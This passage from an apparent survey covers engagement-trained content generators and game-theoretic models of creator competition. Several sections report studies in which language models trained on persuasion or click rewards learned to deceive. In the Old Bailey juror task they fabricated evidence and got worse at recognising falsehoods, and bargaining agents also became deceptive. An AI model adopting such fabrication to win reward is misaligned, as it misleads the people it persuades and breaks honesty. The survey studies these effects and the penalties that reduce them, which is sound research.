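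This repetition also shows how noisy the measurements are. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, yet Qwen's disinformation rate on social media was 1.66% in one set of tests and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Differences of a point or two could therefore be chance, including Llama's first decline under rejection fine-tuning and every change in the sales task. Qwen's rise under text feedback is harder to explain by chance. But El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen texts, so some of the rise could come from the extra training rather than the votes.

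The study also had 38 people compare sales texts for 49 products, written by Llama before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.93% win rate with the personas. The reported significance calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it overstates the certainty.

This check supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people prefer. It doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading pitches, because only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation and it didn't ask participants to judge accuracy. Participants also spent no money, and the check didn't cover election statements or social media posts.

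### Persuading a juror with fixed evidence

A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a setting where fabrication is easier to identify, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and anything the prosecutor cited as evidence from outside the list was a fabrication. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

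They trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror who began with a 10% probability of convicting, training raised the average increase in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The smaller model used false information in nearly every case against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of cases against a neutral one. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

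To find out why, the researchers analysed 8,800 attempts at persuasion, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change their mind and citing false information. Logical argument also worked, but the reward for success was the same whichever strategy the model used.

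When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were accurate, later versions labelled more of them accurate than earlier versions did. Training had made the models worse at recognising falsehoods as well as more likely to use them, so deliberate deception doesn't explain all the fabrications.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result for bargaining. Agents rewarded only for getting good deals became deceptive, even though the training included an explicit anchor to the original model. Jurors and bargaining partners are not social media users, but like El and Zou's personas, they judge messages they cannot fully verify.

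### Video advertisements in 2026

By 2026, companies had extended click training from text to video. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A language model that can also process images chooses a strategy, such as editing the advertiser's footage or generating new scenes, and then writes instructions for a video generator and editing software. It can also look up top-performing ads and write a script that imitates their storytelling, which automates the copying that human creators do by hand. The training changes the language model but not the video generator.

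Ordinary view data reflects both a video's appeal and the recommender's decisions about who saw it. To separate the two, ByteDance made 12 videos per product and showed them at random on reserved traffic, bypassing the ranker. It kept videos with at least 1,000 showings and paired the best and worst in each group to train the reward model. These labels can still be noisy. If 12 equally good videos each had a true click-through rate of 3%, then after 1,000 showings each, the luckiest would typically be near 3.9% and the unluckiest near 2.1%.

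A second reward model screens for clickbait and defects. Annotators compared pairs of videos on criteria that included coherence and consistency with the product, and the researchers trained the model only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. In a live test on TikTok, training the generator with both rewards raised the click-through rate by 2.72% and the conversion rate by 2.63% over a version trained only on examples. The rise in conversions suggests that the extra clicks did not come only from idle curiosity. Neither figure measures whether the videos' claims about products became more or less accurate.

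Cheng, Wang and colleagues' *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that connects the generator to the recommender. One model predicts what a user would like to see, and other models make a video ad to match. The reward combines real clicks, likes and purchases with the predictions of ranking models already running in the advertising system, so a ranker's score for a video can train the generator before anyone has seen that video.

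The reward for a video y is

R(y) = R<sub>feedback</sub>(y) − Σ λ<sub>c</sub> · max(0, τ<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>c</sub>(y))

The sum covers two constraints c, video quality and fit with the user's interests. A video that meets the threshold τ<sub>c</sub> incurs no penalty, and one that falls short incurs a penalty of λ<sub>c</sub> for each point below it. The system adjusts λ<sub>c</sub> during training according to how badly videos violate the constraint. This prevents a video with many predicted clicks from looking bad. But quality here means stable images, synchronized sound and well-placed effects, so an attractive video that makes a false claim about a face cream can satisfy both constraints.

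In live tests, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. A better way of encoding videos raised it by about 0.9% on its own, so generating personalized videos added roughly another 1%.

### When a click reward damages accuracy

Suppose an unsupported claim raises an item's expected reward by Δ. A checker catches the claim with probability d, and the reward then falls by λ. Training favours the claim when

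Δ > λ · d

Without a checker, the right-hand side is zero, so any false claim that attracts clicks increases the reward. Δ tends to be large when people have to decide before they can verify the claim, as with notifications and headlines. It is small when invention barely raises the score, as with the search rankers, and it could be negative if the reward came later and included refunds or complaints.

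Some common safeguards leave this inequality almost unchanged. An anchor such as AdLlama's KL term limits how far a generator moves, whether towards truth or falsehood. Raising the share of posts with invented numbers from 1.66% to 4.79%, and changing nothing else, would add only about 0.02 to KL, roughly a tenth of what always picking the better of two drafts would add. An anchor strong enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful learning.

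Instructions to be honest have a similar weakness. El and Zou told their models throughout to be faithful, but this did not keep them faithful. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models definitions of honest and dishonest strategies. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of dishonest strategies per case by 6% to 14%, but the effect faded during training. The models' written reasoning showed that they could identify the prohibited strategies, but they still used them. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made their recognition near-perfect but barely improved their behaviour.

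Penalties worked better because they change the reward. When each type of dishonest strategy reduced the reward by 0.3 points, the number of types per case fell by 55% to 57%. When training also started from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction was 60% to 72%. However, the penalties limited the gain in persuasion. With penalties but no honest examples, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 26% to 27%, whereas training on belief alone had increased it by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger.

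The penalty also depended only on whether a prosecutor fabricated evidence in a case, not how often, so fabrications after the first added nothing to it. This may help explain why the penalties reduced coercion more than distortion. Because the same model imposed the penalties and measured the results, some of the apparent improvement could be undetected fabrication.

Greater accuracy doesn't always reduce clicks. In *Interactor*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that has written descriptions for Baidu's search ads since May 2026. Its reward is the sum of predicted clicks and two pass-or-fail scores, one for useful knowledge and one for consistency with the advertiser's web page. The system scored 0.872 for faithfulness to that page, up from 0.726 for Baidu's previous system, and its predicted click-through rate was 12.4%, up from 12.3%.

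The previous system used the same rewards. Interactor's improvement came from a checker whose explanations identify phrases that the web page does not support. The generator then revises its text. When the researchers withheld the explanations and gave only a pass or fail, faithfulness was 0.706, so a generator apparently learns more from a specific correction than from a low score.

This kind of checker needs a source to compare the text with, such as the product page for an ad, the video for a notification or the article for a news post. A platform that trains on clicks can then add a reward for agreeing with that source. But the checker will approve a faithful summary of a dishonest product page, and it has no source to compare against when a generated video invents a miracle cure.

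## Competition between creators when engagement decides who is shown

Testing, copying and click training all improve a creator's items, but whether those items reach anyone also depends on what rivals post, and rivals are improving their items too. Researchers study this competition with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### The quality-and-gaming game

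*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) introduces a game in which two or more creators each make one item and decide how much quality q and how much gaming g to put into it. On a feed that counts reposts, quality might mean careful fact-checking and gaming might mean an outraged tone. On a feed that counts watch time, gaming might mean tricks that keep people watching after they have stopped enjoying themselves.

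Quality (q) and gaming (g) both raise the item's engagement score, but gaming does so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike gaming. A user's utility measures how much better or worse off an item leaves them. Doing something else has a utility of zero, so users leave if an item's utility is below zero.

The creators choose simultaneously. Then a user arrives, and the platform shows the highest-scoring item among those this user would accept. Creator i's payoff is

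U<sub>i</sub> = P(the platform shows item i) − c(q<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>i</sub>)

Winning the user is worth 1, and the creator pays the production cost c either way.

A creator who wants a higher score first adds gaming, which is cheaper than quality, until the user is about to leave. Any further gaming requires extra quality to keep the user. The creator adds no more quality than that, because splitting the same money between quality and gaming raises the score more. So items with more gaming also have at least as much quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for every equilibrium in which users are identical and gaming costs something. If users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole feed.

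### A worked example

Suppose there are two creators, all users are alike, and

- score = q + g
- utility = q − g + 0.2
- cost = q + k · g

The 0.2 is what users get from an item made with no effort, and k is the price of gaming. Users leave once g exceeds q + 0.2, so an item at their limit costs q + k(q + 0.2). No creator will spend more than 1, the value of winning for certain. The highest affordable quality is therefore

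q<sub>max</sub> = (1 − 0.2k) / (1 + k)

This is 1.0 when gaming is free (k = 0) and 0.6 when k = 0.5.

A creator who refuses to game will lose. With k = 0.5 and a budget of 1, an honest creator can make an item with quality 1.0, which scores 1.0. A rival with the same budget can combine quality 0.6 with gaming 0.8 and score 1.4. The rival wins, and the user gets a utility of 0 instead of the 1.2 that the honest item would have provided.

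The creators can't each settle on one item, because whenever they tie, either could win by spending slightly more. At equilibrium they choose how much to spend at random, which is called a mixed strategy. In this example every level of spending from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a creator who spends 0.7 wins 70% of the time. On average each spends 0.5, so together they spend the whole value of the prize and neither makes a profit.

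This explains why costlier gaming can lower quality. Competition keeps average spending at 0.5 per creator whatever gaming costs. All of that goes into quality when gaming is free, but when k = 0.5, about 0.23 goes into gaming, which leaves 0.27 for quality. The winning item's average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.38. Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users this average falls steadily as k rises, for any number of creators, provided k is below 1.

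In the example, the average falls to about 0.23 as k approaches 1. Once k exceeds 1, gaming takes more effort per point of score than quality does, so creators abandon it and the average jumps back to 0.67. Making gaming slightly harder may therefore worsen a platform's content, but making it much harder improves the content.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, could improve quality, because creators would no longer have to spend effort finding out what to game. In the example, though, users would gain nothing, because easier gaming brings better videos but more misleading thumbnails, and the two effects cancel out. Users' utility is exactly zero when gaming takes no effort. When k = 0.5, it averages 0.0007 and is above zero only if both creators spend less than 0.1, which happens 1% of the time.

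### Anger and likes on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues used an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users to check whether quality and gaming rise together. Participants had rated the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in their chronological feed, including how angry each author seemed, from 0 to 4. The researchers used anger as a proxy for gaming and the number of likes as a proxy for quality.

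Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that angrier tweets always have more likes, the correlation was 0.131 in the personalized feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets, the correlations were 0.048 and 0.004 respectively, and the second is indistinguishable from zero.

Likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. Many other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, also correlated with more likes. This fits the simpler explanation that people like emotional tweets. The data are compatible with the theorem but do little to support it.

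### Ranking by engagement, by quality or at random

Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with two alternatives. One ranks by quality alone, which is an ideal case because platforms usually can't observe quality. The other picks at random among the items that the user would accept. Creators adapt to whichever rule is in force. For the two creators in the worked example, their formulas give these averages:

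| Ranking rule | Quality of the item shown | Engagement score | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free gaming (k = 0) | 0.67 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Engagement, k = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.0007 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Engagement ranking produces the most engagement in this table, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that no quality ranking can beat it when all users are alike. When users differ, the result can reverse. Their proof uses two creators, gaming that is free for creators, and a large number N of user types, whose tolerance for gaming ranges from almost none to fairly high. An item with as much gaming as the most tolerant users will accept drives away everyone else. Each creator therefore aims at one type, can expect to win only about 1/N of users, and so invests little in quality. For large N, average engagement is at most about 0.62 under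 engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. A platform that cares only about engagement could lose at least 7% of it by ranking on engagement. The proof covers large N, but numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough for the reversal.

The case for publishing the formula is weaker in the same setting. With free gaming and N well-separated types, the average quality users see is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking.

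Surprisingly, if users are identical and effortless items are worth something to them, as with the 0.2 above, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random ranking. If effortless items are worth nothing or less, users get zero welfare under both rules. With two types of user, either rule can be better for users. A tolerant user sometimes sees an item made for a less tolerant one, and is better off because it contains less gaming than they would have put up with.

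Random ranking wins in the example because creators stop trying and users happen to enjoy effortless items. If those items are spam, the advantage disappears, so the example is a weak argument for random feeds. It is more useful for showing how completely competition for engagement can use up what users would have gained from better content.

### When creators split into niches

In the game so far, all users agree on what quality is. In reality tastes differ, so creators also have to decide whom to please. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, represent users and items as vectors, lists of numbers like those X uses to find candidate posts. One number might stand for drama and another for comedy. The recommender matches items to users in the same way as X, and shows each user the item with the highest sum of products. An item's genre is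 the direction of its vector, and its quality is the vector's length. Creators earn 1 for each user they win and pay

cost = (length of the item's vector)<sup>β</sup>

A high β means that costs climb steeply as quality rises.

Suppose one user wants only drama, (1, 0), and another wants only comedy, (0, 1). A pure drama that gives the first user a value of r costs r<sup>β</sup> to make. A comedy-drama that gives both users r has the vector (r, r), whose length is √2 · r, so it costs 2<sup>β/2</sup> times as much. It can win at most twice as many users. At β = 1 it costs 1.41 times as much, so it can be cheaper per user than the pure drama. At β = 2 it costs twice as much and the two approaches break even, and at β = 4 it costs four times as much, which makes it more expensive per user.

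Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this is the exact threshold. More generally, if users form two equal groups whose vectors are at an angle θ, and length is measured in the ordinary geometric way, the threshold is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common (90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°. Below it, all creators work in the same compromise genre and compete only on quality, while above it they specialize. The number of creators does not affect the threshold.

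With two groups of users and a finite number of creators, the equilibrium above the threshold contains infinitely many blends of drama and comedy, because no creator knows which blend the others will choose. The blends reduce to two genres only in the limit of infinitely many creators, and even those two lean towards each other unless the groups have nothing in common.

Niches also let creators earn a profit. When everyone makes the same genre, competition drives profit to zero, as in the quality-and-gaming game. In the example with two users and two creators, each specialist spends 2/β and wins one user on average. The profit for each is 1 − 2/β, or 0.5 at β = 4.

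The researchers estimated thresholds from MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. The threshold fell as the recommender used more numbers to describe each person's taste, so a recommender that distinguishes tastes more finely should encourage more niches. The researchers assumed the production costs, and no film-maker took part, so the estimates show that tastes are varied enough for niches to form at plausible costs, but not that creators would form them.

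These results fit the copying seen in search contests, where students and language models competed on one query with one ranker. That setup resembles a market where all users have the same taste, for which the theory predicts a single genre.

### Exposure or engagement

A creator in this vector model earns the same from every user who is shown the item, whether they watch for a second or an hour. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates earnings by multiplying the chance of being shown by how well the item matches the user. In this second model, creators have no production costs but divide a fixed total among features such as drama and comedy.

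The change can reverse a creator's best choice. In the earlier example of the drama fan and the comedy fan, suppose the recommender shows items in proportion to their match, and the rivals' items have a total match of 1 with each fan. A creator can make a pure drama, which matches the drama fan at 1, or a half-and-half blend, which matches each fan at 0.5.

| | Chance with drama fan | Chance with comedy fan | Total exposure | Total engagement |
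|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure drama | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blend | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A creator who wants exposure should make the blend, but one who wants engagement should make the drama, because a weak match reduces both the number of showings and the engagement per showing.

Acharya and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of their game, each creator targets a single feature. They assume that users' tastes vary and that every user cares at least slightly about each feature. Under one of their two serving rules, the result also requires enough competing creators.

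Targeting a single feature does not guarantee variety, because all creators could choose the same one. What they choose depends on how strictly the recommender favors the best match. In the model, a temperature τ controls this strictness, and the chance of showing an item is proportional to e<sup>match/τ</sup>. With two items that match a user at 0.5 and 0.1, the better one gets 98% of showings at τ = 0.1 but only 51% at τ = 10. In a simulation with MovieLens tastes, 15 features and 100 creators, all the creators chose the most popular feature at τ = 100, and they spread out most widely at τ = 0.01. At high temperatures, creators lose few showings to rivals who target the same feature, so none has a reason to leave the most popular one.

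Acharya and colleagues recommend low temperatures because both creators and users did better at them. But they define a user's utility as engagement, so their model can't show the harm that Immorlica and colleagues describe. The strictest rule, which shows each user only the best match, was less stable. Under it, simulated creators who took turns switching to their best option reached an equilibrium in 269 of 360 runs, compared with all 360 at temperatures of 0.1 or higher.

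### If creators can post more than one item

All these games assume that each creator offers one item, which poorly describes an operator who uploads hundreds of videos a month. The assumption is still common in recent work, including *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) and Chen, Li and Preuss's *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026).

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, reverse it. Their creators keep to a fixed niche and choose how much to post. Creator i's share of user j's attention is

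x<sub>i</sub> e<sup>βw<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> x<sub>k</sub> e<sup>βw<sub>kj</sub></sup>

Here x is the number of items and w is how much the user likes that creator's work. This β measures how precisely the recommender matches items to tastes and is unrelated to production costs.

More precise matching reduces total output. Suppose two creators each have one fan (w = 1) who doesn't care for the other creator's work (w = 0), and each item costs as much as one user's full attention is worth. In equilibrium, each creator makes 0.5 items per period if the recommender ignores tastes (β = 0), but only about 0.09 at β = 3. Each still gets one user's worth of attention on average, but posting more now takes little attention from the other creator.

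Yao and colleagues, four of whom worked at Meta, treat the lower output as bad for the platform, since a rich pool of content keeps users coming back. Whether the missing items are a loss to users depends on the items' quality, which is fixed in this model. Creators can't choose between making better items and making more of them in either kind of model, and that choice becomes important once an extra item costs almost nothing to make.

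### If the platform doesn't know what users like

In the quality-and-gaming game, the platform knows each user's utility and never shows an item that would leave the user worse off. Real clickbait, however, works because people can't judge a video until they click on it.

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, let sellers choose how often people click, for example through a thumbnail, while the value μ of what people find after clicking is fixed. The platform has to learn both numbers. In one version, its benefit from an item with click rate s is

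sμ − λ(s − μ)<sup>2</sup>

The second term is a penalty for thumbnails that make an item look better or worse than it is. With λ = 5 and μ = 0.8, the platform's objective is highest at a click rate of 0.88, where it equals 0.672. The seller wants as many clicks as possible, so it prefers a rate of 1, which lowers the platform's objective to 0.6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a platform that always recommends the best item keeps losing, even if it knows every item's true value. The seller of the best item will be chosen anyway, so they have no reason to avoid exaggerating. The platform has to withhold future recommendations from sellers who exaggerate.

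A platform's errors in estimating users' tastes matter more when creators adapt to those estimates. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies a platform that estimates tastes from noisy ratings. Such estimates usually include regularization, a correction that pulls them towards zero to reduce the effect of noise. The pull is stronger where there is less data. If a catalogue has 90 mainstream items and 10 niche ones, a moderate correction could turn true tastes of 0.8 for mainstream and 0.6 for niche into estimates of 0.72 and 0.30. With a fixed catalogue this does no harm, because the user still gets a mainstream item, which they do prefer. But creators who can adapt will make items to match the estimates, which understate the user's taste for the niche. In experiments with MovieLens and Amazon ratings, Wang and colleagues found that users did best with a weaker correction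 when creators could adapt.

In Chen and colleagues' model of a platform funded by advertising, the most profitable algorithm shows some people videos that are worth less to them than the attention they take, even when the platform has complete information. The larger audience encourages the creator to put in more effort, which improves the video for everyone else. When viewers' valuations are private, the platform can turn less of their enjoyment into advertising revenue, so it becomes more selective about which creators to support. Niche categories are harmed most, and some can disappear. The vector models leave out this effect, which reduces variety.

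### If the platform learns as it goes

The basic games also assume that the platform can judge a new item immediately. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that has to choose which creators to recommend based on their past work, before it has seen the new item. Creators with a good reputation can therefore put less effort into new items and still be recommended.

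Under two standard learning algorithms, creators' effort goes to zero in the long run. The algorithms adjust less as they gather data, so a good video adds less and less to a creator's future reach. In a typical case where creators value each period at 90% of the one before and cost is the square of effort, the proof for one of the algorithms shows that effort in period t is at most about 9/√t. This limit is 0.09 after 10,000 periods, on a scale where an effort of 1 costs as much as one recommendation is worth.

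The result depends on the platform using creators' past records to decide whom to recommend. X's feed predicts reactions to each post separately, which ties a creator's reward more closely to the current post and should weaken the effect. New creators have no record to rely on. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) analyzes a related problem they face, which is deciding how much to invest in quality before the platform knows anything about them. A learning rule that treats their quality as fixed may identify good newcomers efficiently but give new creators too little incentive to invest in quality.

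## What changes when content costs almost nothing to make

In most of the games so far, creators bear a cost for producing content. A generator removes most of this cost, for one competitor or for all of them. Whether creators who work without a generator can survive then depends on how much the generator still depends on their work and which viewers it serves badly.

### The Tullock contest

The quality-and-gaming game is winner-take-all. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a gentler contest. If creator i puts in effort x<sub>i</sub>, then

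share of attention = x<sub>i</sub> / (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>)

If attention is divided in proportion to effort, a creator who supplies 30% of the effort gets 30% of the attention. Suppose two creators compete for attention worth 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. In equilibrium, each spends 0.25, gets half the attention and makes a profit of 0.25. Under winner-take-all ranking, the same two creators would together spend 1 on average, leaving them no expected profit.

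Cheaper production still brings a large advantage. With two creators, each one's share of attention equals the rival's unit cost divided by the sum of both costs. A creator whose unit cost is a quarter of the rival's gets 80% of the attention, and one whose unit cost is a hundredth of the rival's gets 99%. As the cost approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, so in Tullock's original contest a generator that produced content at no cost would drive everyone else out.

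### A generator that learns from its rivals

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, a different model from the one on posting volume, add one feature that changes this result. Their generator can only be as strong as the human work it learned from. On a topic where people have produced a total of s, the generator's output counts as

g = α · s<sup>β</sup>

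Here α measures how efficiently the generator uses its training data, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, 100 units of human work give the generator a strength of 10, and 25 units give it 5. If people stop working, its strength falls to zero.

These units combine quality and quantity, so a thousand weak clips can count for as much as one good film. The size of the audience can also depend on human work, as μ · s<sup>γ</sup>, where μ is the topic's popularity and γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much additional human work increases the audience.

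In the exclusive version of the contest, the generator is a single outside competitor and everyone else works by hand. Creator i gets x<sub>i</sub> / (s + g) of the attention. The simplest case has β = 1 and a fixed audience. The generator then takes α / (1 + α) of the attention whatever people do, and they compete for the rest. For the two creators above, the results are:

| | No generator | α = 1 | α = 9 |
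|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's share of attention | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Each creator's spending | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Each creator's profit | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

Both creators stay in every column, although at α = 9 they produce and earn a tenth of what they did before.

Yao and colleagues prove several results about the exclusive contest:

- It has exactly one equilibrium if β is at least as large as γ, meaning that the generator gains at least as much from extra human work as the audience does. Creators can reach this equilibrium by gradually adjusting what they make.
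- On a single topic, creators with lower costs produce more and earn more. When another person joins, the existing creators produce less in total.
- With a large audience and many creators, total human output stays between two limits that grow with the topic's popularity and the creators' efficiency. Neither limit depends on β, and a higher α lowers only the bottom one.

In their simulations, human output and income both fell as the generator improved, so the last result is better described as survival than as symbiosis between people and generators, which is their reading. They also acknowledge that some individuals may do much worse than people as a whole.

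Creators survive in the single-topic model partly because of its assumed costs. Making x costs c<sub>i</sub> · x<sup>ρ</sup>, so when ρ is above 1, the first small piece of work costs almost nothing and making a little is always profitable. Real creators also have fixed expenses, such as rent and equipment. If these came to 0.05 for each of the two creators above, they could cover them at α = 1 but not at α = 9.

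### When every creator can use the generator

In the inclusive version, each creator chooses between working by hand and using the generator for free. Each person who uses it adds the generator's strength, g, to the competition, while s counts only human work. If s is 100 and g is 10, people who work by hand get 91% of the attention when one person uses the generator, 50% when ten do, and 9% when a hundred do.

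This contest may never settle when there are several topics. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators, A and B. When A switches to the generator, B faces more competition and produces less content. The generator then has less to train on, so A goes back to making content by hand. This gives B a reason to switch to the generator, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

On a single topic, an equilibrium exists if β + γ is at least 1. In this equilibrium, the creators with the highest costs use the generator and the most efficient ones work by hand. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, the proportion using the generator approaches 100%. A larger audience lowers that proportion because it raises the reward for making more than the generator can.

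Other equilibria can exist, so the researchers searched for them in 100 simulated games with 100 creators each. Creators with higher costs were again more likely to switch, though the choices of those in the middle were hard to predict. As β rose, the total output and income of people working by hand fell, but their average output and income rose, sometimes above those of generator users. Yao and colleagues attribute this to weaker competition among the few who remain. Part of the rise is selection, because removing the least efficient people from a group raises its average even if nobody left gains anything.

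Another simulation had five topics of different popularity and one outside generator. People concentrated on popular topics while the generator was weak, but moved towards niches once β passed a certain point. Yao and colleagues explain that popular topics give the generator more to learn from. Niches don't always protect people from the generator, though. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the generator gets 50% of the attention on a topic with one unit of human work, but only 9% on a topic with 100 units.

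### History and news

The formula g = α · s<sup>β</sup> assumes that the generator retains nothing from its training data once people stop creating content. This is reasonable for news but not for a topic like the causes of the First World War. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) allows for training data that keeps its value or loses it over time. Its model treats all human creators as one team that competes with one generator for a new user in each round. The generator starts out worse than the team and catches up as the team publishes.

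One of their simulated topics, taken alone, shows how this works. A human item costs 0.56 to make, and winning the user is worth 1. At first the human item wins 68% of the time, for an average profit of 0.12. If training data keeps its full value, the gap narrows with each item. After 31 items, the team would win less than 56% of the time and lose money on another item, so it leaves the topic for good.

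If the data instead loses half its value each round, the generator never has more than one item's worth of data to learn from. The team can then publish in every round and still win 66% of the time. Even a loss of 4% per round keeps the team just above break-even indefinitely.

Whether the team leaves a lasting topic also depends on its costs. Two equally good items each win half the users, so a team that could make an item for less than 0.5 would never have to leave, however good the generator became. Esmaeili and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, in every lasting topic, the team starts to lose money at some point.

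When data ages, the team can also stop publishing for a while and let the generator's knowledge become outdated. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that alternating short periods of work with equally long pauses can earn close to half of the best possible income over a long period. They also construct a case in which publishing in more than a tenth of the rounds loses money overall. Real creators would struggle to follow this advice, because anyone who kept publishing during the pause would get the attention the others gave up.

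### Niches that the generator neglects

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, finds a different reason for handmade work to survive. In that paper, a generated item is as good as a handmade one, but the generator makes too much of some kinds of content and too little of others.

In the model, each creator makes one variation on the same subject. The subject might be a dog playing with a tennis ball, where some viewers want a Shiba Inu and others want a different breed. Creators who work by hand put in effort to make the variation they like. Using the generator takes no effort but produces a random variation, because steering it precisely would also take effort.

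If a niche has v viewers and n items, viewers give v<sup>a</sup> · n<sup>1−a</sup> likes in total. With a = 0.5, 100 viewers and 100 items produce 100 likes, while 100 viewers and 400 items produce 200, or half a like per item. In general, an item's earnings are proportional to

(p / q)<sup>a</sup>

where p is the niche's share of the audience and q is its share of the content. An item earns 1 when the two shares are equal.

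Suppose that half the viewers want Shiba Inus and half want retrievers, and that a = 0.5. Before the generator existed, content matched demand and every item earned 1. The generator makes 80% of its pictures of retrievers. If everyone uses it, then:

- a retriever picture earns √(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.79
- a Shiba Inu picture earns √(0.5 / 0.2) = 1.58
- the average generated picture earns 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.95

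The platform takes a fixed percentage of these earnings, so its revenue falls by 5%.

Someone who makes Shiba Inu pictures by hand could now earn 1.58 minus the cost of the work, which is more than the generator's 0.95 if the cost is below 0.63. As people return to handwork, the niche fills up and its pictures earn less, until both methods leave creators with the same amount after costs. If handwork costs 0.4, this happens when a Shiba Inu picture earns 1.33, which leaves 0.93 after costs, the same as the generator's new average.

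| Cost of a handmade item | Creators working by hand | Shiba Inu share of content | Loss of platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 or more | 0% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 38% | 0.7% |

Nobody in the retriever niche works by hand in any of these cases.

People can abandon handwork even where it has become more profitable. If a Shiba Inu picture costs 0.8 to make by hand, its maker earned a profit of 0.2 before the generator and could now earn 0.78 by hand. But using the generator earns 0.95, so the maker switches. In Chaimanowong's version of this example, the cost is 1 and everyone uses the generator. At that cost, people return to handwork only if the generator devotes less than about 14% of its output to the neglected niche.

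Chaimanowong also proves that content can never match demand exactly unless the generator's output already does. If the match were exact, every item would earn the same. Generated items would then earn as much as handmade ones without the cost of handwork, so everyone would use the generator, and the content would take on its 80/20 split. Some mismatch must therefore remain for the handwork that reduces it to earn back its cost. The result holds even under Chaimanowong's proposed bonuses for high-earning items, because generated items can earn them too.

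Creators as a group gain from the generator in this model, since all of them can use it. For people who can't or won't use it, the outcome depends on their niche. A person who draws retrievers by hand at a cost of 0.8 would go from a profit of 0.2 to a small loss if everyone else used the generator, although the generator may well have learned from that person's pictures. Chaimanowong cites evidence from the illustration site Pixiv that creators who did not adopt generators lost the most attention.

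The mismatch can also grow from one generator to the next. Chaimanowong simulated ten periods in which viewers' tastes formed two separate clusters and each new generator learned from the previous period's posts. Without bonuses, the content drifted into the gap between the clusters, which held few viewers, and the platform's revenue ended about 22% below its maximum.

### Whether to share work with a generator

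If generators depend on human work, creators might protect themselves by withholding it. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study a platform that runs its own generator and trains it only on work that creators agree to share. The platform pays these creators a fraction ρ of the generator's revenue, divided in proportion to how much work each one shared.

A creator who shares content with the generator makes it stronger, and the generator then draws attention away from all creators, including the one who shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that a creator benefits from sharing exactly when ρ is larger than the fraction of attention the creator would have without sharing. Popular creators therefore have the most reason not to share.

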